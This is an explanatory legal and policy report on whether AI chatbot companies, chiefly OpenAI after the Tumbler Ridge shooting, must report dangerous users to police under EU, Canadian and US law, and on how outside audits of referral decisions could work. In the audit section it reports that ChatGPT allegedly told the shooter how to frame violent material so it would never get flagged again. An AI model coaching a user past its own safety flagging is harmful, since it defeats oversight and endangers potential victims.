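Private conversations are unlikely to make ChatGPT an online platform, because a platform has to make information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. The customised GPTs in OpenAI's public catalogue come closer to meeting that test, but they might not qualify if a regulator considered the catalogue a minor feature of ChatGPT.

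OpenAI's DSA report for 2025 covers ChatGPT and its search function, the GPT catalogue, the developer forum and the video generator Sora. It includes notices of illegal content, which are a hosting duty, and mentions complaints and outside disputes, which are platform duties. It does not mention Article 18, the hosting rule on suspected crimes. OpenAI may have reported on more than the law requires, so the report is not an admission that private conversations count as hosting. But if OpenAI accepts the hosting rules on illegal content for a product, it would struggle to explain why Article 18 doesn't apply to that product too.

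### Who could review a decision not to notify

Even if Article 18 covers private conversations, the DSA has no procedure for appealing a company's decision not to notify the police. The user has no reason to appeal, and the person in danger usually doesn't know the conversation exists. The DSA doesn't require the company to record why it closed the case, although a regulator could ask for any records it has.

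A regulator could still investigate a suspected breach of Article 18 after an attack. For the largest services, the Commission and the national regulator can demand the data they need to check compliance. Users can complain to a regulator about any breach of the DSA and seek compensation for damage it causes them. A victim who never used the service would probably have to rely on national law instead.

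Article 41 also requires the largest services to have a compliance department independent of their operations. Its head reports directly to the company's top management body, which must approve any decision to remove that person. At OpenAI, this could let an investigator bypass the managers who closed a case. The compliance head can warn the management body about a breach but has no power under the DSA to make a referral.

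European whistleblower protection requires a possible breach of EU law. If Article 18 applies, an employee who takes the case to the Commission's anonymous channel could also point to such a breach.

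## Duties to report and to warn in Canada and the United States

Neither Canada nor the United States has a law like Article 18 of the DSA. In either country, an argument that an AI company had a legal duty to report a dangerous user must rely mostly on negligence law, and it usually starts with a California case about a therapist.

### The Tarasoff decision

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told Lawrence Moore, a university psychologist, that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar so that he could be committed. Officers questioned Poddar, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return Moore's letter, told staff to destroy it along with Moore's notes,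 and stopped any further attempt to commit Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

Negligence law doesn't normally require people to control a stranger or warn others about him unless they have a special relationship with him or the potential victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, such as by warning the victim or calling the police. The court let the victim's parents proceed with their claim against the therapists, even though one of the therapists had alerted the campus police, but rejected their claim against the officers. The parties settled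 before a jury could decide whether anyone had been negligent.

Later law in California narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender in custody had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if released. The county released him without warning anyone, and he killed a five-year-old within a day. The same court found no duty to warn, because he had not identified a particular child. Since 1985 a California statute has limited therapists' liability to serious threats that a patient communicates against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. The Texas Supreme Court refused to adopt the duty in 1999, while Washington's extended it in 2016 to foreseeable victims whom the patient had never named.

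Canada's leading case, *Smith v. Jones* (1999), concerns permission to disclose. A psychiatrist working for a defence lawyer had learned that the accused planned to kidnap and kill prostitutes in a Vancouver neighbourhood. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed disclosure despite legal privilege and set three tests: a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a danger of death or serious injury, and imminence. It treated imminence as urgency, which can exist even when the attack has no date. OpenAI's threshold also refers to imminence, but without that explanation.

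### How well a chatbot company fits

The comparison with therapists is weakest on the relationship itself. A therapist accepts each patient and owes them professional care, whereas people can use ChatGPT just by agreeing to its terms of service. California courts have found special relationships outside medicine, usually where one side depends on the other and the other has some control. In 2018, they found one between universities and their students. Users do confide in chatbots, and OpenAI can close their accounts. But a court would have to extend the idea a long way to find that OpenAI has a special relationship with more than 900 million people.

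*Tarasoff* holds therapists to the standards of their profession, but trust and safety reviewers have no licence and no agreed standard for predicting violence. That may be why one Tumbler Ridge complaint describes the staff who wanted to contact the police as threat-assessment professionals. If they were, a court could judge the company by what such professionals would have done.

The claim could fail under the *Thompson* rule, which requires an identifiable victim. The public does not know whether the messages OpenAI reviewed in June 2025 named a person or a school. A threat against one small secondary school might meet this requirement, since the people inside form a group the police could protect, but general talk of gun violence probably would not.

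The plaintiffs have a stronger argument on foreseeability. Courts often have to decide what a defendant should have known, but people at OpenAI read the messages, and some reportedly saw them as a warning of real violence. Case notes recording that view would be better evidence than any expert's reconstruction of what OpenAI could have foreseen.

California courts weigh the burden on the defendant and the consequences for the community, so the number of users counts against a broad duty. A chatbot company that warns too readily could send the police to thousands of harmless people, whereas a therapist who does so affects only a few patients. A court could limit the duty to conversations that a person has read and escalated, which would cover the Tumbler Ridge account but almost no others. Like Article 18, that limit could encourage companies to review fewer conversations.

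### The Tumbler Ridge claims

The plaintiffs' failure-to-warn claim depends on a duty of this kind, but their claim that ChatGPT was a defective product does not, because anyone who creates a danger has to take reasonable care even without a special relationship. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a social website owed no duty to a man who died after buying drugs from another user, partly because the site's ordinary features had not created the danger. ChatGPT writes its own replies, so OpenAI would struggle to make the same argument if the chatbot encouraged the shooter.

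The plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI took on the task of protecting others when it chose to scan conversations for violence. People who take on that task can be liable if they do it carelessly, but generally only if the carelessness increased the danger or someone relied on the protection. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew that OpenAI had reviewed the account, so reliance would be hard to show.

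OpenAI's motions so far concern where the trials should take place. On the substance, it could argue that it had no duty to the victims and that a referral in June would not have prevented an attack the following February. The second argument requires guessing what the RCMP would have done with eight months' notice.

Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, may help OpenAI less than it helps social media companies. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the appeals court that covers California let a woman sue a modelling website for failing to warn her about two men who used it to find victims. The court reasoned that a warning would not have required the site to remove or edit anyone's posts. British Columbia faces a separate obstacle, because US courts often refuse to let governments recover the ordinary cost of emergency services from whoever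 caused the emergency.

As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. If the cases stay in California, Judge Corley may first have to decide whether California or British Columbia law applies.

### Canada's Bill C-34

Canadian privacy law already lets companies report users voluntarily. The federal statute for private businesses allows disclosure without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but the company must then promptly tell the person whose information it disclosed in writing. A separate exception lets a company give information to the authorities when it reasonably believes someone is about to break the law.

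Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. As introduced, *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and require it to write guidelines on when companies "should notify" the RCMP. It would not oblige anyone to notify the police of a threat of violence.

| Section | What it would require | What it leaves out |
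|---|---|---|
| 17 | The Commission issues guidelines on notifying the RCMP | Any duty to follow them |
| 51 | A chatbot breaks off when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and directs the user to a crisis service staffed by people | Telling anyone else |
| 58 | The company discloses its criteria for notifying police, "if any", and how often it notified each force | Having criteria, or counting cases it closed |
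| 128 | The minister reviews the law within three years and recommends whether to make notification compulsory | Any commitment to act on the recommendation |

The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's because it requires only a suspicion of a risk and does not mention imminence. The Commission could still recommend notification in a narrower set of cases. It would have to consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner first, and if it rejected a recommendation, it would have to explain why to the Privacy Commissioner.

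Section 52 might allow a stricter rule. It would require chatbot companies to follow any regulations the Commission writes on how to handle users who express an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone. On a broad reading, those regulations could require companies to call the police. But a company would have a good argument against such a regulation, because Parliament would be unlikely to ask for a later recommendation on compulsory notification if it thought it had already given the Commission the power to require it.

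The Commission would have strong powers to enforce the duties that the bill does create. It could summon witnesses, question them under oath, demand documents, send inspectors and issue orders enforceable in the Federal Court. The maximum penalty for a violation would be C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and a company that defied an order could face a larger criminal fine. The Commission could not fine a company merely for ignoring the guidelines. However, inspectors might ask to see case files to check the published number of notifications, and a court hearing a negligence suit could treat the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

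The bill would require social media companies, but not chatbot companies, to preserve violent content for a year after blocking it. Employees could send the Commission information in confidence, but only if they are a "person in Canada", which would seem to exclude an investigator handling these cases in San Francisco. The bill does not prohibit employers from retaliating against employees who send information.

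The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia had asked for the federal bill to include a requirement to report violent content to the police. Sharma, the province's attorney general, said Marc Miller, the federal minister responsible for the bill, had told her the government preferred guidelines.

Other critics think the bill already goes too far. In March, before the government introduced it, Michael Geist (2026) warned that finding dangerous users would almost inevitably mean analysing private exchanges. He recalled the widespread criticism of a 2021 proposal for proactive monitoring and compulsory reports to the police. Bill C-34 addresses part of that objection, because under section 12 companies need not search proactively for harmful content. But the bill exempts private messages on social media,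 not conversations with chatbots, and a chatbot can comply with section 51 only if its software checks what users write for signs of violent intent.

The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* suggests that the "crisis intervention services" in section 51 could include the RCMP, which would expose lawful conversations to the police. That reading is strained, because the section would have the chatbot direct the user to a service, and the user would decide whether to make contact. The article's concern that people will avoid discussing crime or extremism is more plausible.

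The digital rights group OpenMedia supports regulation but told MPs in November that the Commission would be less independent than the Privacy Commissioner. It also wants companies to assess how their safety measures affect privacy and expression (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). These assessments would matter for referrals because section 58 does not require a company to report how many people it wrongly referred.

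The Department of Justice Canada's Charter Statement *Bill C-34* (2026), tabled on 19 October, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the constitutional rights the bill engages. The department notes that the statement is not a legal opinion on whether the bill is constitutional. A compulsory reporting duty would make the question of unreasonable search harder, because private companies would be passing users' conversations to the police on the state's instructions.

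The bill was still in committee in early December. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026), a Canadian policy blog post, reports that one day of public testimony remained and that amendments would follow in the new year. Most of the debate has been about a ban on social media accounts for under-16s, so the police guidelines could pass with little scrutiny. The government has a majority. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes an opposition MP as saying that the government estimates the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. If Parliament passed the bill in spring 2027, the guidelines might not exist until late 2028, and the recommendation on compulsory notification could come in 2030 or later.

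### Reporting laws and proposals in the United States

In the United States, the measures closest to a duty to report threats made to chatbots are laws written for a different danger and bills that Congress never passed.

| Measure | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law | In force since January 2026 | Crisis referrals for suicidal users, and yearly counts of them from July 2027 |
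| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Notice to the police or another authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Requiring Reporting of Online Terrorist Activity Act (2015) | Not passed | Reports of terrorist activity that a company knows about |
| See Something, Say Something Online Act (2020, and later versions) | Not passed when introduced | Reports of suspicious posts and messages linked to major crimes, with loss of Section 230 protection for failing to report |

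SB 53 shows that a state can set a deadline for an AI company to contact the police, but the deadline covers only "critical safety incidents", and a user's plan to attack a school is not one.

The 2015 proposal copied the law on child abuse material and, like that law, did not require companies to search for material to report. Senator Ron Wyden blocked an early version, arguing that companies would report too much because nobody had defined terrorist activity clearly. A law on threats of violence would face the same problem.

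A duty to report is easier to defend in court than a duty to monitor. The Fourth Amendment restricts only government searches, so prosecutors can generally use what a company finds by scanning voluntarily. If the law forced the company to scan, a defendant could argue that the company was acting for the government and ask a judge to exclude the evidence. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), a federal appeals court held that the duty to report child abuse material did not by itself make the internet company AOL a government agent. Congress could therefore probably require companies to report credible threats that their reviewers had already found, although a vague definition of "credible threat" might be open to challenge.

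### What courts and prosecutors can obtain

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over records that it would not otherwise publish. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that Niki Sharma said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's conversations. Less than three months later, Corley ordered the release of most of them, and the litigation led to a date for publication.

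Testimony under oath could matter even more, because it can show who made a decision and what the company's unwritten practices are. In a US case about social media and children, court filings unsealed in November 2025 quoted a former Instagram safety executive's testimony that an account could break the rules on prostitution and sexual solicitation 16 times before Meta suspended it. No transparency report had disclosed that threshold. Meta disputed the plaintiffs' portrayal and said it now removed such accounts immediately. Lawyers could ask Kwon or Altman under oath who closed the Tumbler Ridge case, and a false answer could be perjury.

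British Columbia also wants a court order that changes OpenAI's practices. Federal rules require such an order to describe in reasonable detail what the company has to do, so "report credible threats" would be too vague. A judge would have to choose a reporting threshold, which courts are poorly equipped to do, or prescribe a procedure, such as a second review of disputed cases. A settlement could set either one with more input from specialists. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that Sharma has also asked Canada's federal government to amend the criminal law to ensure accountability for AI.

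Florida is pursuing OpenAI under both civil and criminal law. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a state court on 1 June, accuses the company of deceptive trade practices and of creating a public nuisance. It mainly argues that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it was dangerous. The state could therefore win without showing that anyone should have reported a user. The complaint also names Altman personally and alleges that he directed the company's "safety policies". Except where it relies on public statements, the state makes its allegations on information and belief, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs do with their claim about Lehane. OpenAI has denied Florida's claims, according to Bot Mutiny.

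OpenAI could find it harder to resist the separate criminal investigation into ChatGPT's exchanges with the Florida State University gunman, but prosecutors would have to prove any charge beyond reasonable doubt. They would also need a legal theory of how a company can be criminally responsible for what its chatbot wrote. A decision not to bring charges would not settle whether OpenAI had handled the account well.

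The investigation by a group of US states may reveal more than any single lawsuit, because a subpoena can cover policies and patterns. Little about it is public. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that the Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details and had received no reply. OpenAI said that it would respond "constructively". The attorneys general could ask for every case in which investigators recommended a referral and managers refused. A private plaintiff is unlikely to get those records, and nothing public indicates that the attorneys general have asked for them.

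### The cases that never reach a court

Courts are slow, so they may end up ruling on a procedure that a company no longer uses. The California Supreme Court decided *Tarasoff* almost seven years after the killing. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, the parties were still arguing about where to hold the trials a year and a half after OpenAI closed the case, and the company had changed its criteria in the meantime.

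Judges and juries also know the outcome when they assess a decision. LaBine and LaBine (1996), in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, asked people to assess therapists who had treated potentially dangerous patients. Participants who learned that the patient had later become violent were more likely to find the therapist negligent, although the therapist had done the same things in each version. A jury that knows children died will find it difficult to read the June 2025 messages as a reviewer did at the time. Comparing them with similar messages from users who hurt nobody would help, but those conversations belong to people who are not part of the case.

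People who are wrongly reported seldom sue. Many never learn why the police came, and those who do may not want to make public the messages that led to the visit. Good-faith defences make such a case hard to win, and the damages may be too small to interest a lawyer. Lawshe, the Verizon customer, got further than most, but his case ended in a settlement. A company's lawyers will therefore see many more claims over missed threats than over false alarms, even if false alarms are far more common.

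## How outsiders could check the decisions

Courts mostly see cases in which somebody got hurt and somebody sued. An outside reviewer could also examine cases that never reached court, including those in which a company reported a harmless user or dismissed a dangerous one. No AI company appears to allow this for its decisions about telling the police, but social media companies and regulators have tried three similar arrangements.

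### Existing models

| Model | Powers | Who pays | What it could see of a referral decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding rulings on single posts, advice on policy | Meta, through a trust | One case in detail, if somebody brings it |
| Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessment | Judges whether members keep to its principles | Member companies and donors | Answers to emergency requests, but not a company's own referrals |
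| Privacy regulator's inspection | Can order a company to produce documents | The public | Any record relevant to privacy law |

The Oversight Board takes appeals from users and questions from Meta. Meta must obey the Board's rulings on individual posts. It must respond to policy recommendations within 60 days but can reject them. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trust makes it hard for Meta to punish the Board for an unwelcome ruling, though the Board still depends on Meta to add money to it.

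Meta's Oversight Board publishes its reasons, so outsiders can read what a post said, which rule Meta applied and why the Board disagreed. By the end of 2021, people had sent the Board more than a million appeals, and it had decided 20 cases, overturning Meta in 14. The Board deliberately picks difficult cases, so that 70% rate doesn't show how often Meta is wrong overall.

The Board also depends on Meta for information. In October 2021 the Board complained that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" about cross-check, the programme that gave prominent users extra review. Facebook had not mentioned cross-check when it asked the Board to rule on Donald Trump's suspension. Critics also object that the Board is slow and hears very few cases.

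A similar board for a chatbot company could publish its reasoning on a few hard cases each year. Outsiders would learn more about the threshold for reporting from that than from a phrase like "imminent and credible." The board couldn't rely on appeals to find cases, because nobody outside the company knows about a case closed without referral. It would need the right to choose cases from the company's files.

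Internet companies, human rights groups, investors and academics founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008, after Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities account information that helped them imprison the journalist Shi Tao. They agreed on principles for handling government demands. An assessor periodically examines how each member company applies these principles by interviewing staff, reading internal policies and working through real cases. The company chooses the assessor from a GNI-approved list and pays the fee. GNI's board, which includes companies and outside groups, then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to apply the principles.

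In the 2018–19 round of assessments, the board of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) found that all 11 companies it assessed were making good-faith efforts to follow GNI's principles on free expression and privacy. The companies may be well run, or the standard may be lenient; the public summaries contain too little detail to tell. Companies can also withhold privileged or secret material from assessors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, resigned from GNI in 2013 because it thought US surveillance law kept the member companies from speaking openly.

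GNI's use of real cases is worth copying, but its principles would need to change. They mainly protect users from companies that give governments too much, and an assessor of referrals would also have to check whether a company had told the police too little.

### A regulator's order in British Columbia

A regulator can seek information from a company without being invited to. In February 2026, the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia (OIPC), which the provincial legislature funds, asked OpenAI about its policies and its products' interactions with the Tumbler Ridge shooter. According to the OIPC's account in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026), OpenAI did not comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI then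 asked the provincial Supreme Court to review the order. The OIPC's *Newsroom* dates the announcement of that challenge to 27 October, eight months after the first request.

OpenAI did not immediately explain its objection to reporters. It has a right to test the order in court, but the dispute shows that a company can delay the use of a legal power by resisting it. Scassa writes in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* that big US companies often dispute whether Canadian privacy commissioners may investigate them. Her examples include Facebook and the facial recognition company Clearview AI, whose challenges have gone through the courts of three provinces.

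The OIPC may never judge the June 2025 decision, even if OpenAI hands over everything. Its investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information in its responses, including whether those responses could influence behaviour. The policies it has requested could still help explain how OpenAI handled the account.

An earlier investigation had similar limits. The OIPC announced in May 2023 that it would examine ChatGPT with the federal regulator and other provinces, and the findings came out three years later. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2026) describes several concerns about how OpenAI first developed the product, as well as steps the company took to protect Canadians' data better. According to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*, federal commissioner Philippe Dufresne called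 companies' duty to disclose risks to the authorities "a separate issue" that Parliament might take up.

Privacy regulators are well placed to investigate a company that reported a harmless user, but they would be an odd choice as the main judges of whether a company reported too few people. The Digital Safety Commission proposed in Canada's Bill C-34 would have a more suitable mandate, if Parliament creates it.

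### What came of Canada's requests

In March 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged over the previous 12 months. Solomon said Altman had told him that reassessments were already under way (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

No result appears to have become public by early December. OpenAI may have finished the work and reported several people to the RCMP, or it may have re-read only a few cases. It is unclear whether the request covered users outside Canada, whom the RCMP would have had little reason to investigate.

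Solomon's request had a weakness even if OpenAI carried it out in full, because the company was judging its own decisions by criteria it hasn't published. He could have asked OpenAI how many cases it re-read and how many it then referred. Those figures would not have identified any user, and outsiders could have compared them with the company's later referrals.

Solomon also turned to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body that funds research, tests AI systems with foreign counterparts and advises developers. BetaKit reports that OpenAI was to write a report for the institute to examine on its new systems for identifying "high-risk offenders and repeat policy violators". On 10 April Solomon said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on its own report (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*). He promised that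 "we will get accountability". The institute does not appear to have published its report.

If "protocols" means written procedures, the institute could learn how OpenAI defines an imminent threat and who has to approve a referral. It would still need case files to find out what staff did in practice.

In March, OpenAI also promised to consider how Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing could help review high-risk cases involving Canadian users. Bélisle-Pipon (2026), a critic of Canada's response, describes this commitment as access to the company's safety office. The experts could improve decisions, but they would be advising OpenAI, and someone who helped close a case should not audit it later.

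In her February letter, O'Leary also committed OpenAI to work with the Canadian government on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", but she did not offer an outside audit.

### The auditors promised to the White House

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). No public commitment appears to require those auditors to look at user referrals. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and these could bring referrals into the audits if officials treat the handling of dangerous users as an internal control. A company could also add referrals to its auditor's contract without waiting for the standards.

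### How to audit closed cases

Suppose a company's human reviewers close 100,000 cases a year without reporting the user. An outside auditor should draw a sample of these cases directly from the system's logs, because managers asked to prepare a list could leave out awkward cases. Independent reviewers with experience of threat assessment then judge each sampled case again. They see the text that the original reviewer could see and the criteria in force that day, but not the original decision or anything that happened later.

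Each reviewer judges whether the case met the company's criteria and whether the company should have told the police. If a reviewer thinks the company should have reported a case that did not meet the criteria, the fault lies in the criteria, and retraining staff would not fix it.

A random sample finds very little when mistakes are rare. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that 300 random cases contain no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. Statisticians approximate this with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the size of an error-free sample to get the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence. For 300 cases, that rate is 1%, so the company could still have wrongly closed 1,000 of the 100,000 cases.

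If reviewers checked a sample of 3,000 files and found no wrong closures, that ceiling would fall to about 100 cases. But if only ten closures were wrong, they would have to read about 26,000 files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The auditor can do much better by reading more of the cases where mistakes are likely. These include cases that reached an investigator, cases in which somebody recommended a referral, and cases involving users who came back after a ban. In an invented example, 1,000 of the 100,000 closed cases fall into these groups. The company wrongly closed 80 of them and 20 of the other 99,000.

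| Sample | Serious cases read | Ordinary cases read | Wrong closures it would find on average | Ordinary errors still possible if the sample finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | 3 | 297 | 0.3 | 1,000 |
| 300, mostly serious | 200 | 100 | 16 | 2,970 |
| 4,000, including every serious case | 1,000 | 3,000 | 81 | 99 |

By weighting the sample towards serious cases, the auditor finds about 50 times as many mistakes with the same amount of reading, but then has to correct for the weighting. Each serious file represents five cases, so 16 errors in 300 files give an estimate of 80 errors among 100,000 cases. That is an error rate of 0.08%, compared with 5% in the sample.

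The weighted sample of 300 provides almost no information about ordinary cases, as the last column shows, so a thorough audit also needs a large ordinary sample. If three reviewers each spent 20 minutes on every file in a sample of 4,000, the review would take 4,000 hours, or a little over two years of one person's work, which a large AI company could easily afford.

An auditor can weight a sample toward disputed and serious cases only if the company recorded who disagreed and how serious each case seemed. If the company kept only the final decision, the auditor would have to guess which cases were disputed. A language model could help by ranking the files, but one trained on the company's past decisions might repeat the company's mistakes.

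An audit of closed cases also can't find conversations that nobody reviewed. According to Vennavally-Rao, ChatGPT reportedly gave the Tumbler Ridge shooter its advice about fiction on her second account, so that her violent material would "never get flagged again". If OpenAI's systems never flagged that account, it wouldn't be on the auditor's list. Only a separate check of unflagged conversations or returning users could then find it.

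### When the reviewers disagree

The auditor has to measure how often the independent reviewers agree, and the simple percentage is misleading. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 files and each would refer 50. They would both refer 20 of the same files, and each would refer 30 that the other would close. They agree on 940 files, or 94%, but only because each would close 950 of the 1,000.

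Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this. It takes the amount by which agreement exceeds what chance would produce and divides it by the largest excess possible. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two people who each referred 5% of files at random would agree on 90.5% of all files, so for an observed agreement of 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

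Low agreement would mean that whether a user is reported to the police depends heavily on which reviewer gets the case. Reviews of hospital deaths have had the same problem. For *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had doctors review the records of 111 patients who had died. The doctors rated almost a quarter of the deaths as at least possibly preventable, but they often disagreed about the same patient.

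An auditor should therefore count a closed case as a clear error only if all the reviewers would have referred it. The auditor should count cases on which the reviewers disagree separately. Those cases are the most useful for improving the criteria, but they are weak grounds for blaming the employee who closed them.

### Why referrals need auditing too

If an auditor looked only for missed threats, a company could get a perfect score by reporting everyone, so the auditor also has to count the harmless people the company reported. At OpenAI's recent rate of just over 200 referrals a quarter, reviewers could read every referral.

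Mixing referrals into the files also keeps the test fair. If reviewers knew that every file came from a closed case, they would know the company's decision before they read the file. The auditor should include enough referrals that reviewers can't reliably guess the decision.

For referrals, the auditor could also compare the reviewers' judgments with what the police found, if officers will share it. A referral can be reasonable even if the user turns out to be harmless, so the auditor should ask the police only after the reviewers have finished.

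### Objections

The people in the sample didn't expect strangers to read their conversations, and the company had already decided not to report most of them. But the company's staff have already read these files, and to limit the intrusion, the auditors could work on the company's computers and take nothing away. They could also replace a school's name with "the user's former school", which hides the place but keeps the user's connection to it. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, the company would also need an exception to show the conversations to outsiders. Users' consent is one, and the company could ask for it in its terms. These measures work reasonably well for a few thousand flagged cases, but less well for unflagged conversations, where an audit would expose people who had given nobody cause for suspicion.

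Hindsight is easier to deal with, because the auditor can hide the outcome from reviewers. This doesn't work for a famous case like Tumbler Ridge, because any competent reviewer would recognise it. Reviewers could instead judge less familiar conversations with similar content. The share they would refer would be a fairer guide to how the Tumbler Ridge messages should have looked in June 2025 than anyone's opinion of those messages now.

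Legal privilege is a harder problem, because a company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outside auditor may lose the right to keep that advice from plaintiffs. Without the advice, the auditor can still judge whether a decision was right, but may not be able to find out why the company made it. A victim's lawyer could also demand the audit report and quote every error in court. US law lets banks show privileged documents to federal examiners without giving up the privilege, and it protects some hospital safety reviews from use in lawsuits. Congress could give these audits similar protection, as long as the original case files stayed available to the courts. Without such a law, the problem has no complete solution, and a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise against a voluntary audit.

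An audit could also disrupt a police investigation by alerting a suspect or influencing a witness. This risk applies mainly to referrals, because the police usually don't know about cases that the company closed. The auditor could wait six months, leave out any case that the police asked to protect, and publish the number left out. The police should make that request themselves. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI cited the RCMP's investigation as a reason for secrecy, although the RCMP had not requested secrecy.

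If a reviewer finds a closed case that still poses a threat, waiting six months would be dangerous. The reviewer should return the case to the company the same day, and the company should have to have it reconsidered by someone who did not make the first decision.

The last objection is that auditors go easy on the companies that pay them. Under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Facebook had to hire an outside firm to assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that period that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. The DSA audits have the same weakness, since each company chooses its own auditor.

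The best way to make an audit credible when the company pays for it is to have someone else choose the auditor. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm and charge the firm for the work. Neither Canada nor the United States has given a regulator that power over AI companies' referrals. Until one does, a company that wanted a credible audit could fix the fee in advance, let an independent body pick the auditor, and give up any right to edit the report except to remove details that would identify a user.
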